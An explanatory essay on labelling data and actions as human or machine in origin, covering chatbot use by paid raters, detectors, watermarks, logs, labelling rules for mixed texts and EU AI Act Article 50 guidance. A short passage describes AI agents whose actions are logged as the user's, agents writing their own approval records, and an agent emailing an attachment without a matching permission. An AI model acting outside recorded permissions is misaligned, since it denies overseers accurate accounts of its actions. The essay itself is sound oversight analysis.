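# Can data and actions be reliably labelled as human or machine in origin?

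## Why the source of data and actions matters, and how it can be established

A source label shows whether a person, an AI system or both produced an item or took an action. The item may be an essay, a photograph, a piece of code or a single mark on a rating form, and the action may be sending an email or approving a payment. AI developers want these labels so that they can separate what people wrote and preferred from what models produced. Those who oversee AI systems want them because they need to know who did something before they can hold anyone to account. A label is easy to attach but harder to get right, even in ordinary work.

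Suppose a company pays a rater by the hour to compare pairs of chatbot answers. The rater must use their own judgement to say which answer is better and why. Unsure about one pair, the rater pastes both answers into a different chatbot, which picks the second and gives some reasons. The rater drops one reason, rewords the rest and types the result into the form. The company records it as a human judgement, and it enters a training set under that label.

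Some people hired to produce training data have used AI to do the work. *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, HuffPost Greece's account of a New Scientist report, describes a worker called "Carol" who first used AI to check her training work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income. She then found it easier to run everything through a chatbot. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found several contractors on OpenAI projects who had lost their work over AI use. One admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it removes people immediately once it confirms a breach.

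Confirming a breach is the awkward part. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, the people who review contractors' work must not use AI-detection tools, because the tools are "not reliable", and should judge the overall pattern instead. In practice they look for repetitive words, a certain style of punctuation and work that arrives very quickly. (Mercor says that it also invests heavily in systems to detect misuse.)

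### What trainers and overseers need to know

The rater's job is an example of human data work, which is paid writing, rating or annotation that people do to train or evaluate AI models. Nieman Lab describes hourly workers on Outlier, a platform run by the data company Scale AI, who label training data, draft test prompts and grade the accuracy and grammar of model outputs. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* compares this work to editing, because much of it consists of judging whether text is clear, accurate and natural.

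Developers use people's ratings to train a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026) breaks into four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. First, people rank the model's possible outputs. Developers then combine the rankings where several people judged the same output. Next, they use the rankings to build a reward model, a program that scores any output by how well it meets the criteria. Finally, they adjust the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. If a ranking reflects a chatbot's opinion instead of a person's, it therefore affects the scores of outputs that no rater saw.

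When a chatbot answers in place of a human rater, the harm depends on why the developers wanted a person. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, raters who supply independent evidence, and raters who have some authority because they represent the wider population. If raters merely extend the designers' judgement, a chatbot's answer may do no harm, provided it matches what the designers would have said. On questions of fact it may even help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people and language models together curated preference data better than people did alone, particularly on objective tasks. But if the developers wanted to learn what the public finds offensive, or to give a representative group a say in how the model behaves, even a sensible answer from a chatbot is no substitute for a person's.

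Developers can also openly use a language model to do the ranking, which Coyne notes is much cheaper, so a developer who pays for human rankings and unknowingly receives a model's has overpaid. For large collections of text, another worry is model collapse, in which models get worse after training on too much model output.

Data that is correctly labelled as human can still be bad. One contractor told Cox of sometimes picking the worst output on purpose to sabotage the training. It would still be correct to label those ratings as human.

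Overseers have a similar problem with actions. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks for someone. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that services often log an agent's request "indistinguishably" from a request by the user. This is partly because people give agents their own login details. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, describes this practice and says that a company receiving the agent's requests "may struggle to distinguish an agent from a human".

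Even a genuine human approval may mean less than it seems to. NIST also warns that people who receive too many approval requests learn to click "allow" by reflex, so a person can approve an action while hardly deciding anything. An overseer may therefore need to know who made the decision, who wrote the message and who sent it, which a single label of "human" or "machine" does not distinguish.

### Four ways to establish source

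Evidence of an item's source can come from the item itself, a mark added by the generator (the AI system producing the output), a record kept during production, or a person's declaration.

The item itself is the only evidence that is nearly always available. A detector, a program that infers source from content alone, needs nobody's cooperation and can be applied to items of any age. But Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that finished prose contains no complete record of how its author conceived and corrected it. People can write in ways that resemble model output, and they can revise a model's draft until it resembles ordinary human writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that detectors have only "a limited success rate". The rater's case is harder still, because the reworded explanation is short and the rating is just a choice between two answers, with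 no style for a detector to analyse.

Marks added by the generator avoid the need to guess origin from style. A watermark is a statistical or hidden signal that a generator puts into its output so that someone can recognise it later, such as slight biases in word choice for text or faint patterns across the pixels for images. Developers can also have the generator attach metadata containing a cryptographically signed record of the file's origin. Such marks can support a more specific finding than a detector can. *SynthID-Image* (2025), which describes the watermark on Google's AI-generated images, distinguishes detecting that an image is AI-generated from establishing where it came from, and notes that even a reliable detector would not necessarily establish the source.

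An intact mark is good evidence that a particular generator was involved in producing an item, but a missing mark shows very little, because the generator may never have added one or someone may have removed it. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), concludes that no foolproof method exists. It also describes attacks that make authentic media look synthetic, so positive results need to be interpreted with some care too. Text is especially hard to mark reliably. Signed metadata under the main industry standard works only inside files with room for it, such as PDFs. Paraphrasing can defeat text watermarks, which are also weaker in short passages. Our rater paraphrased a short passage and typed it into a form, which is close to the worst case for both methods.

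A record kept during production captures some of the process as well as the result. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports on keystroke data from 928 participants in three online studies, collected by a small program embedded in the survey to flag AI-assisted answers. "Bob", another worker in the account by HuffPost Greece, was assigned to catch colleagues who used AI, with a tool that took screenshots at random moments. Some had ChatGPT open in another tab, and others had desktop folders whose names revealed their AI use.

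Such a record misses whatever happened outside it. A rater who consults a chatbot on a phone and retypes the answer leaves no browser tab to capture. Logs of AI agents have the same weakness. Zhao (2026) observes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no field in a log can reveal an event that was never written to it. Who writes the log also matters, because an agent often records its own approvals.

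The remaining way to establish origin is to ask the person. *AI Watermarking* (2026) distinguishes disclosure by users, who label what they publish, from disclosure by the companies that provide the models. Here, "declaration" means disclosure by users. A declaration can cover things that no other evidence can, including help that left no trace and the reasons for seeking it. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) recommends that authors declare the role AI played, in a structured form, whereas a detector can at best indicate that AI may have played one. Schnell's own paper, for example, states that GPT-5.6 Pro proposed early structures and wrote parts of early drafts, and that Schnell then rewrote most sections and checked the literature.

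People can lie in declarations, and some have strong reasons to. Schnell risked little by being candid, whereas a rater under a contract like Mercor's could lose the job. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who collect text from paid online workers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers, nine said workers had still told them about it unprompted. That is somewhat encouraging, but it does not show how many workers used AI without saying so.

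### Error rates, with a small count

Three numbers describe how well a labelling method performs. Suppose a company holds 200 written answers, 160 by people and 40 by a chatbot. The example excludes answers with both kinds of contribution, because counting errors on them would first require a separate rule for labelling them. The company runs a detector on all 200 answers, and it flags 36 of the chatbot's and 8 of the human ones.

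The false positive rate is the share of human items that the detector wrongly labels as machine, here 8 out of 160, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of machine items that it wrongly labels as human, here 4 out of 40, or 10%. The base rate is the share of machine items in the collection, here 40 out of 200, or 20%.

Of the 44 flagged answers, 8 (18%) came from people. This is well over three times the false positive rate, because it is a share of the flagged answers, while the false positive rate is a share of all the human answers. The share of flagged answers that come from people depends on the base rate, meaning how many of the answers the chatbot wrote. If it had written only a couple of the 200, most of the flagged answers would have come from people, even though the detector worked equally well.

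### What "reliable" means for each use

Is this detector reliable? It depends on what the company means to do with the flags.

The company might want a verdict on one person, such as the contractor whose pay stops if the answer is yes. The evidence must then show how likely it is that this person used AI in a way the rules forbade, given this flag and everything else known about the case. If each person gave one answer, relying on the flags alone would lead the company to wrongly accuse 8 people out of 44, which is surely too many to justify a dismissal. The flag is also only part of the evidence needed. Schnell separates the resemblance between a text and machine writing from the claim that a machine produced it, the claim that a particular person used AI, and the claim that this person broke a rule. Each step needs its own evidence, and the last can depend on the details of the rules. The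 reviewers in Cox's report, for example, are forbidden to use even Grammarly or AI translation for their comments, which many writers would not think of as using AI.

Labelling errors matter less when filtering a corpus, because nobody is being accused. What matters is how much machine material remains and which human material is lost. If the company discards all 44 flagged answers, it keeps 156, of which 4 are the chatbot's. This reduces the chatbot's share from 20% to under 3% but also removes 8 human answers. The trade seems worthwhile unless those 8 have something in common. If they all came from people writing in a second language, the filter has removed a group whose writing the company may have particularly wanted.

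How clean the filtered data must be is a separate matter, and Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gives some idea of the tolerance. Wu corrupted preference labels in increasing doses and found that it took between one-sixth and one-third of them to halve the reward signal. This is reassuring about small leaks. But the standard accuracy check barely moved in the meantime, so a trainer relying on that check might not notice a large one. (A chatbot's preference is not necessarily a corrupted label, since it may well agree with what the rater would have said. Wu's result is better evidence about the check than about the damage chatbots do.)

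Someone estimating a share, such as the proportion of answers on a platform that came from chatbots, can tolerate many individual mistakes if the error rates are known for this sort of material and hold steady. The raw count of flags is not a reliable estimate. Here it gives 44 out of 200, or 22%, which is close to the true 20% only because the wrong flags and the missed answers happened to nearly cancel out. In an example of Schnell's, where AI wrote about 100 of 10,000 essays, a seemingly excellent detector raises about 590 flags, which would overstate the share almost sixfold. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct the flag count to roughly the right total without learning which items AI wrote. If the rates came from different writers or an older chatbot, the corrected figure may be no better than the raw one.

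Average error rates help least when labels are used for an audit trail. Zhao gives the example of a firm which states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. Under its policy, each email must be covered by a permission that a signed-in person approved beforehand. One day the agent emails an attachment to an outside address after someone clicks a confirmation in its chat window. The mail system logs the delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no record of one covering it. Testing such a claim requires evidence of whether every action in the period was entered in a record that the agent does not itself write, and whether each one met the policy. A single proven exception disproves the claim, and a missing record can leave it undecided, however many other emails were in order. If the server's log is complete, the records contradict the firm's claim, but they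 do not show what the person who clicked understood or intended.

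## What "human" and "machine" can mean when both contributed

The detector example left out mixed items, which both a person and an AI system contributed to. A lot of real writing is mixed, including the rater's reworded explanation, and the correct label for a mixed item depends on which rule is chosen.

Schnell has a compact way of stating the problem. Call an item's production history Z. This is the full sequence of human and AI steps by which the item came about. A labelling rule, g, turns that history into a source label, Y:

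Y = g(Z)

A detector may infer Y very well even if g is the wrong rule for the user's purpose. For example, a detector that is almost always right about whether a model wrote the first draft is still not much use to a teacher who allows AI drafts but wants the argument to be the student's own.

Schnell suggests that people who call a text "AI-generated" might mean that some machine-produced words remain in it, that most of its words came from a model, that a model wrote the first draft, or that the main argument came from a model. The same text often gets different labels under these definitions. For example, an essay that someone writes alone from a chatbot's outline has a machine's argument but no machine-produced words. If someone instead writes the essay and asks a chatbot to fix the grammar, the text contains a few machine-produced words, but the argument is human.

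Schnell also mentions that "AI-generated" might mean the writer could not have produced the work without AI. This definition is odd because even a perfect record of what happened would not show what the writer could have done alone.

### Counting the words

Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, turn the idea of a labelling rule into something that a program can calculate. They start by marking every word as human, AI or mixed. (Strictly, they mark tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) A mixed word might be one that a person wrote and a model corrected. For each AI or mixed word they also keep the prompt that led to it. So far this only describes what happened. The rule comes in when they calculate the AI share of a passage and compare it with a threshold, τ:

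AI share = words marked AI ÷ all words in the passage

A passage counts as AI if the AI share of its words is at least τ (half of them, when τ = 0.5), and as human otherwise. Mixed words count towards the total but not as AI words, so they lower the AI share and make a human label more likely. Dycke and colleagues note that τ is typically between 0.1 and 0.5, and that the right value depends on the policy someone wants to apply.

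People who build datasets often don't state the threshold τ. Dycke and colleagues counted the AI words in two widely used collections, Mixset and part of DetectRL, and found that every text was labelled AI, although some contained no AI words. The threshold was in effect zero. Only about two-thirds of the texts had more than half their words from AI, so setting τ at 0.5 would change roughly a third of the labels to human.

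Whoever chooses τ must also decide what to apply it to. Dycke and colleagues describe seven definitions of AI-generated text and match them to different uses. The document definition applies the threshold to the whole text. It suits a platform looking for networks of propaganda bots, where a machine has presumably written each post in one go. The boundary definition assumes that a text switches between human and AI passages a fixed number of times, and places the switches where they best fit the word-by-word record. A news outlet might use it to find fake stories that splice machine text into human reporting. The sentence definition applies the threshold to each sentence, which can help a reader see which parts of an article a machine produced.

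People often object only to certain uses of AI, not to every AI sentence. Under the intent definition, a sentence counts only if it passes the threshold and came from a prompt that broke some policy. This suits a teacher who lets students use AI to polish their essays but not to draft them. The content definition is similar, but its policy concerns the sentence itself rather than the prompt. A journal editor could use it to flag a literature survey that a model wrote while ignoring AI sentences elsewhere in the paper.

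The word "content" is a little misleading here. In their experiments, Dycke and colleagues used a content policy that flagged AI sentences if they directly answered the prompt or contained a key idea, even if the person had thought of the idea.

Under the membership definition, any part of a text that doesn't match a large body of human writing counts as AI. Dycke and colleagues imagine a lawyer checking the key passages of a contract against existing legal documents. The author-match definition uses one person's earlier writing instead, so a teacher can compare an essay with the student's previous work. Neither definition depends on how the text was produced. A stock phrase counts as human even if a model reproduced it, and an unusual phrase counts as AI even if a person coined it. That may be fine for the lawyer, who probably cares more about standard wording than about who typed it, but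 it seems plainly wrong as a way to decide who wrote a text.

### Separating ideas from wording

In August 2026 the detector Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI-generated. "Of course I used AI", Druckenmiller replied. Paul Gigot, who edits the newspaper's opinion pages, defended the piece, arguing that what matters is whether an op-ed reflects its author's original argument. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that Pangram's result concerned who wrote the words, while Gigot's defence concerned who came up with the ideas. It adds that Gigot offered no evidence from the writing process, such as chat logs. Policies on AI use increasingly depend on who came up with the ideas.

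Rajendhran and colleagues built a detector that works from an outline of a text instead of its wording. When models wrote from full human outlines, it flagged about 7% of the results, while Pangram flagged 92%. Both detectors could be working properly, since they were applying different rules to texts that a person outlined and a model wrote.

*Decoupling Content and Expression* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that labels ideas and wording separately. *D2C-Routing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two letters for each of its four types, the first for the source of the content and the second for the source of the wording. HH is entirely human, HA is human content in AI wording, AH is AI content in human wording, and AA is entirely AI.

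Bao and colleagues suggest three ways to turn these categories into a yes-or-no label. They would flag everything except HH where AI help is forbidden, AH and AA where AI content could mislead people, and only AA where AI content is acceptable but a machine-like style would spoil the reading. They admit that the scheme is hard to apply when a person and a model take turns, which is a serious gap because people often use chatbots that way.

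The letters can also be confusing, because a text that no person wrote or edited can carry a label that appears to mean "human wording". Bao and colleagues made their AH texts by having models write from a title or prompt and then "humanising" the results. Five human editors revised 250 of these texts, changing more than half of each, and another model or a commercial tool revised the rest. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), which uses the same collection, states that in the mixed types the first letter refers to the origin of the draft, and that the H in AH can result from revision by a model, a tool or a person.

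Knowing where a draft came from also doesn't tell us where its ideas came from. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a peer reviewer who asks a model to write up a few criticisms. The model writes them up and adds another, so a review that the person started includes a criticism that came from the model.

They also tried to measure how often this happens. They gave three models the paper under review and three to five weaknesses copied from a real human review, and asked for a complete review. A model then judged whether each sentence's point followed from the human's list. It judged that 7% to 27% of sentences followed fully, 69% to 86% partly, and 3% to 5% not at all, depending on which model wrote the review. The exact figures may be off because a model made these judgements. But they suggest that a model expanding someone's points tends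 to add to them, so "the ideas are human and the draft is AI" is usually too simple a description.

### Classes based on the order of events

Another approach is to name the common production histories and give each its own class. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, did this for PAN, a long-running series of competitions in identifying authorship. Their six classes are:

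- fully human-written
- human-written, then machine-polished
- machine-written, then machine-humanised
- human-initiated, then machine-continued
- deeply mixed, with some parts by a person and some by a machine
- machine-written, then human-edited

This avoids the confusion over AH by putting editing by a person and disguise by a machine in separate classes. But it has no class for plain machine text, which the organisers left out of the data. The classes also don't record who supplied the ideas, even though Bevendorff and colleagues describe them as reflecting "ethical and intellectual accountability". If the classes are meant to reflect accountability, it surely matters whether the person who edited a machine's draft had supplied the argument.

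Machine text with human edits is also the rarest class, with 2,557 of the 140,756 test texts. That probably reflects the cost of hiring editors more than how people write. Zou and colleagues left such texts out of their own collection, partly because people may edit differently when they know someone will examine their edits.

New schemes keep appearing, and they do not match the old ones. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses four classes: human, low AI involvement, high AI involvement and fully AI. A model produced the "fully AI" texts by continuing a brief human opening. Under PAN's scheme, those texts seem to fit "human-initiated, then machine-continued" much better.

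### One answer under each scheme

Suppose someone has to write a 400-word answer. They decide what points to make and ask a chatbot to turn them into a draft, which has 20 sentences of 20 words each. The writer then replaces 45% of the words by hand, one for one. Assume that the chatbot added no ideas of its own, though judging by Zou and colleagues' figures, it probably would.

The final text has 180 human words and 220 AI words, so its AI share is 220 ÷ 400, or 0.55. Under the document definition, it counts as AI at τ = 0.5 and as human at τ = 0.6.

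Under several of the other definitions, the label also depends on where the changes fall. The writer might have replaced nine words in every sentence, or rewritten the first nine sentences completely and left the other eleven alone. The table shows the labels in both cases.

| Labelling rule | Nine words replaced in every sentence | First nine sentences rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI words remain | AI | AI |
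| Document, τ = 0.5 | AI | AI |
| Document, τ = 0.6 | Human | Human |
| Boundary, with one switch | Nearly all AI | First 180 words human, last 220 AI |
| Sentence, τ = 0.5 | All 20 sentences AI | 9 human, 11 AI |
| Sentence, τ = 0.6 | All 20 sentences human | 9 human, 11 AI |
| Intent, only polishing allowed, τ = 0.5 | All 20 sentences AI | 9 human, 11 AI |
| Content, no key ideas in AI sentences, τ = 0.5 | AI wherever a sentence has a key idea | AI wherever one of the last 11 has a key idea |
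| Membership or author match | Depends on the reference texts | Depends on the reference texts |
| Two axes, going by who had the ideas | HA | HA |
| Two axes, going by who wrote the draft | AH or AA | AH or AA |
| PAN classes | Machine-written, then human-edited | The same, or deeply mixed |

Raising τ from 0.5 to 0.6 changes every sentence's label from AI to human if the changes are spread evenly, but changes no labels if they are concentrated in nine sentences. The intent definition gives the same labels as the sentence definition because the writer asked for a draft, which a polishing-only policy forbids. If the writer had drafted the answer and asked the chatbot to polish it, every sentence would count as human under the intent definition, however many words the chatbot had changed.

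The two-axis scheme produces the sharpest disagreement. If "content" means the ideas, the content is human. The wording is 55% AI, so HA seems the natural label, though the scheme has no official threshold for wording. If "content" means the draft, the content is AI, and the only doubt is whether the writer's edits are enough to make the wording human. At 45%, they fall slightly short of what Bao and colleagues required of their editors. Someone applying a policy against AI content would therefore clear or flag this answer depending on which meaning of "content" they used.

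Even the word count depends on a judgement about how to label each word. Suppose the writer moved some of the chatbot's surviving phrases into different sentences, and the record-keeper marks 21 of those words as mixed instead of AI. The AI share drops to 199 ÷ 400, just under 0.5, and the answer becomes human at both thresholds.

None of these labels is wrong, and more information about the answer would not make them agree. Which one to use depends on what the label is for. If a company is paying for a person's judgement, the source of the ideas matters most, and this answer might well be acceptable. If the contract forbids any use of a chatbot, the writer has broken it, and would have even if they had rewritten 95% of the words instead of 45%. Someone worried about training a model on machine prose would care about the share of AI words, and perhaps about the length of the unedited passages.

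### Who authored it, who directed it and who answers for it

Here, authoring an item or action means producing the words, the code or the action itself, and directing it means deciding that it should be produced and for what purpose.

Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to deal with the company's overdue invoices. The agent draws up a plan to email 30 customers and suspend four accounts, and the manager clicks "approve" without reading it. The agent authored the plan, the emails and the suspensions. The manager directed the general effort to collect the invoices, but did not choose the four accounts or even know that the plan involved suspending any. It seems fairest to say that the agent also directed the suspensions and that the manager only permitted them.

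Another manager dictates every step, telling the agent to open a particular account, suspend it and send the customer a message the manager has written in full. This manager directed everything and authored the message, while the agent authored only the suspension and the sending.

If the company labels each suspension by who carried it out, both get the label "machine", and if it labels them by whether a person authorised the action, both get "human". Neither rule distinguishes a decision that a person made from one that a person merely approved. To tell them apart, the company would need to know what the manager asked for before the agent made its plan, as well as what the manager approved afterwards. Dycke and colleagues keep a comparable record for text by storing the prompt behind each AI word.

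Responsibility depends on people's roles and duties and on who could have stopped the action. Both managers may have to answer for the suspensions, and the one who did not read the plan has, if anything, the weaker excuse. The production history may not include the facts needed to assign responsibility, so a labelling rule cannot determine it from Z alone.

Schnell makes a similar point about scholarship. A mathematician may rely on a computer algebra system for a long calculation and still be responsible for the result, and the software does not become an author. On the same basis, Schnell accepts full responsibility for the paper that GPT-5.6 Pro helped to draft. This seems right, but it means that a named person taking responsibility for a text is very weak evidence that they wrote it.

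### Whether two labels are enough

There is still a decent case for labelling things simply "human" or "machine", because a simple rule is easier to enforce. Mercor's contract, for example, forbids language models altogether, so nobody has to argue about whether 45% is a lot of rewriting.

Two labels are also adequate for bulk machine text. When a model produces thousands of pages from short prompts and nobody edits them, nearly all the rules based on production history agree. The model supplied the words, the draft and most of the ideas, and the AI share is 1, so the choice of τ makes no difference. Detectors also do far better with two classes. The best system at PAN 2025 scored 0.99 on telling human from machine text and 0.65 on the six classes, although the texts and scoring methods differed.

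The case against is that much writing is very different from bulk machine text. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) discusses *Hypnocracy*, a book that the Italian author Andrea Colamedici published under the name Jianwei Xun and later revealed to be co-written with AI. Even a working detector would either flag certain sections or, if Colamedici had edited heavily enough, pass the whole book as human. Readers would learn little from either result about how the book was written.

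Dycke and colleagues saw something similar on a smaller scale when they recorded 99 people writing short texts, mostly with a model's help. On average, about 51% of a text's words came from AI, and the text switched between human and AI about 23 times. The participants had instructions to use the model in most tasks, so the figures do not measure how common such writing is. But they suggest that a text written this way has no obvious point at which it stops being human.

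The argument from enforcement is also weaker than it first appears. A ban on all AI use makes it clear what counts as a breach, but it does not help anyone detect one. It also gives the same label to someone who accepted one grammar correction and someone who had AI write everything, a difference that matters a lot if the penalty is losing a job.

On balance, two labels are reasonable for sorting large collections if whoever applies them states the rule and sets mixed items aside. Rajendhran and colleagues did roughly this with their million training documents, keeping those Pangram had labelled human or AI and discarding those labelled mixed. An employer deciding whether to dismiss a contractor cannot discard mixed cases, because the contractor's work may well be mixed.

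## Where lawmakers have drawn the line

Someone sorting a large collection can set aside items that are partly human and partly machine-made, but lawmakers have to tell publishers how to treat them. The European Union has struggled to write a workable rule. Between December 2025 and July 2026, its drafters abandoned one way of classifying mixed content and reversed their position on machine translation.

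### A classification that did not survive

Article 50 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies to disclose certain uses of AI, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can comply. Under the first draft of the Code, from December 2025, organisations would have sorted their deepfakes and AI-written articles into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". The final version of 10 June 2026 drops this classification in favour of detailed rules on how labels look and where they go, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Freshfields.

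The Code's icons keep part of the distinction, with one for fully AI-generated content, one for AI-modified content and a basic one that comes with a second, interactive layer of information. In user tests across several member states, people noticed and understood the icons better when they included an explicit word such as "modified", which is a good reason to include one. But the tests concerned the people who see the icons, and a reliable label also requires different publishers to choose the same icon for the same article.

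Freshfields does not say why the classification was dropped. A likely reason is that it did not affect the legal duty. Article 50 covers content that AI has "generated or manipulated", so a publisher whose article falls under it must disclose the AI use whether AI generated or manipulated the article. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a page of questions and answers, stresses that the Code adds nothing to companies' obligations under the Act, and compulsory classification would have looked much like a new obligation. The icons avoid that problem because they are optional.

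Sorting would also have been hard. The drafters would have had to choose between rules that give different labels to cases like the 400-word answer in the previous section, and the Act gave them no reason to prefer one.

### What Article 50 covers

The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026) contains its guidelines on Article 50 of the AI Act. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably follow them closely.

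Article 50 gives different duties to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them professionally. Providers of chatbots must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI. Providers of generators must mark the output in a form that software can read, for example with a watermark or signed metadata. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking output.

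The marking duty starts from a very broad category of synthetic content, which the European Commission says includes content "mixed with human-created material". This is equivalent to setting a threshold close to zero in the word-counting rule that Dycke and colleagues describe. Without exemptions, the duty would apply to an essay in which a chatbot had corrected one comma. The Act's exemptions prevent this, and they depend on what the AI did to the text rather than how many words it supplied.

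### Editing, and the case of translation

One exemption is for AI that assists with "standard editing", which the guidelines define as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. Fixing grammar and lightly polishing the style both qualify. Editing stops being standard when it materially changes the meaning, style or intent. A related exemption covers AI that does not substantially alter its input or the input's meaning. Summaries need marking, and so does rewriting that goes beyond minor corrections.

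The wording is unclear about rewriting that changes only style. Under the definition, a change of style alone can be enough to require marking, but the example of rewriting that needs marking is text whose "style, structure and meaning" have changed. If a chatbot makes a stiff letter friendlier without changing what it says, the letter seems to need a mark under the definition, but someone could argue from the example that it does not.

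Translation was more contentious. The European Commission published its *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) on 8 May. The law firm Covington (2026) reports in its summary that the draft listed AI translations, summaries and the colouring of black-and-white images among the substantive changes that require marking. On 3 June the banking association AFME objected in its *Consultation Response* (2026) that the translation example seemed to contradict the draft's own account of the two exemptions. AFME also argued that a change of structure or style should not generally count as substantial, for instance when a summary draws only on the text supplied.

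Under the July text, translation and colouring black-and-white images are exempt from marking, but summaries still need it. Only the Commission's reading of the law changed in those ten weeks.

Both positions on translation are defensible, because a translation keeps the author's ideas but replaces every word. An AI translation of a human text is entirely AI by word count, but the scheme with separate letters for content and wording labels it HA, for human content in AI wording. The May draft treated the new wording as decisive, while the final text gives priority to the preserved meaning. The final text seems the better reading of an exemption that depends on whether AI has altered the meaning. Treating summaries differently is also reasonable, because the choice of what to leave out can change the message. But someone who wants to keep machine prose out of a training set would prefer the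 May version, because a translated book may now carry no mark.

The exemption for translation covers the provider's hidden mark, but not the deployer's separate duty to label public-interest text. Lara Translate's *EU AI Act Article 50 and AI Translation*, a guide from a company that sells translation software, notes that a translated article on a matter of public interest may still need a visible label. The guidelines appear to support this reading, because they give a translation that a person has reviewed as an example of text exempt from the labelling duty. That exemption would be unnecessary if the duty never applied to translations.

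The editing exemption is also hard to apply automatically. A general chatbot corrects grammar, translates and writes whole articles, so the exemption covers only some of its outputs. If the provider adds the mark as the chatbot produces the text, its software must work out whether the chatbot has only polished a paragraph or changed its style. The European Commission says that deciding whether an alteration is substantial takes a "case-specific assessment", which would be hard for software to make across millions of requests. A cautious provider might mark everything. The mark would then be good evidence that text had passed through the chatbot, but it would show very little about what the chatbot had contributed.

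### Code, short answers and agents

The guidelines exempt source code from marking, even if a machine produced all of it. They define source code as material that a computer is meant to interpret, compile or execute. The exemption can extend to comments in ordinary language that form an integral part of the code. When the draft came out, Conventus Law (2026) published an analysis by a lawyer at Bird & Bird, who thought that comments inside the code would be exempt but that a separate README file, which explains a program to its users, would not. The final wording supports the lawyer's view on comments but leaves open whether README files are exempt.

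The Commission reasons that Article 50 exists to stop people being deceived, and that content nobody is meant to read cannot deceive them. This argument works for configuration files but is weaker for code in general, which programmers read all the time. It also does not help a developer who wants to know which code in a training set came from people.

Very short outputs, including single words and data labels, are also excluded. The Code doesn't require a watermark on text below 200 tokens. A provider that follows the Code might therefore leave no mark on the short answer the rater got from a chatbot.

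Under the guidelines, providers must mark any text, images, audio or video that an AI agent produces and people will perceive. The duty doesn't cover the agent's web requests, browser clicks or intermediate reasoning. In the earlier example of the agent that emailed 30 customers and suspended four accounts, the duty covers the emails if they are long enough, but it doesn't cover the suspensions, which an overseer would surely most want to trace.

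A separate duty partly fills this gap. Providers must design any agent that interacts with people to disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. If a provider cannot tell in advance whether an agent will interact with a person, the agent should identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The analysis in Conventus Law notes that the Act never uses the word "agent", so the Commission is using guidance to settle a question that legislators left open. But the disclosure duty protects people who interact with an agent, so it produces no disclosure when an agent changes records through a website without interacting with anyone.

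### Text that a person has reviewed

AI text on matters of public interest needs no visible label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The guidelines require a person with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine the substance, including checking the facts. A spell-check or a quick approval is not enough. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off, the exception no longer applies.

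This exception has more to do with responsibility than authorship. In one of the Commission's examples, a company's compliance staff have reviewed an AI-generated sustainability report. The published report needs no label, even if a machine wrote every word. There is no such exception for the hidden mark that the provider must add. AFME asked for one, but the final text does not include it. The same report can therefore comply with the rules while carrying a machine-readable mark that identifies it as AI and no label visible to readers.

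It may also be hard to check afterwards whether the exception applied. Freshfields reports that organisations following the Code must name the person with editorial responsibility and document how their review process works, but need not record each review. An outsider could therefore confirm that a newspaper has a review process, but not that anyone followed it for a particular article.

AI content can also lawfully lack a label because private individuals have no labelling duty when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The guidelines' examples include students who have AI write their homework and individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. The scope of this exception also seems to have changed since the May draft. According to the analysis in Conventus Law, that draft refused the exception to someone who shared a deepfake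 of a local mayor to criticise the mayor's policies.

Images that are unlikely to mislead need no visible label either, so a wholly AI-generated cartoon of a historical event can appear without one. Broadcasters wanted an even narrower duty. The *Joint letter to the European Commission on the AI Act draft Guidelines* (egta, 2026) warned that labelling large amounts of harmless content would teach audiences to ignore labels. The concern is fair, but labelling fewer items to keep the warnings effective also makes a missing label weaker evidence that a human made the item.

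### When a signature makes a decision human

Token human review is an older problem in European data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. There are exceptions, including for explicit consent, but the word "solely" also seems to let organisations avoid the rule much more simply, by having an employee click "approve".

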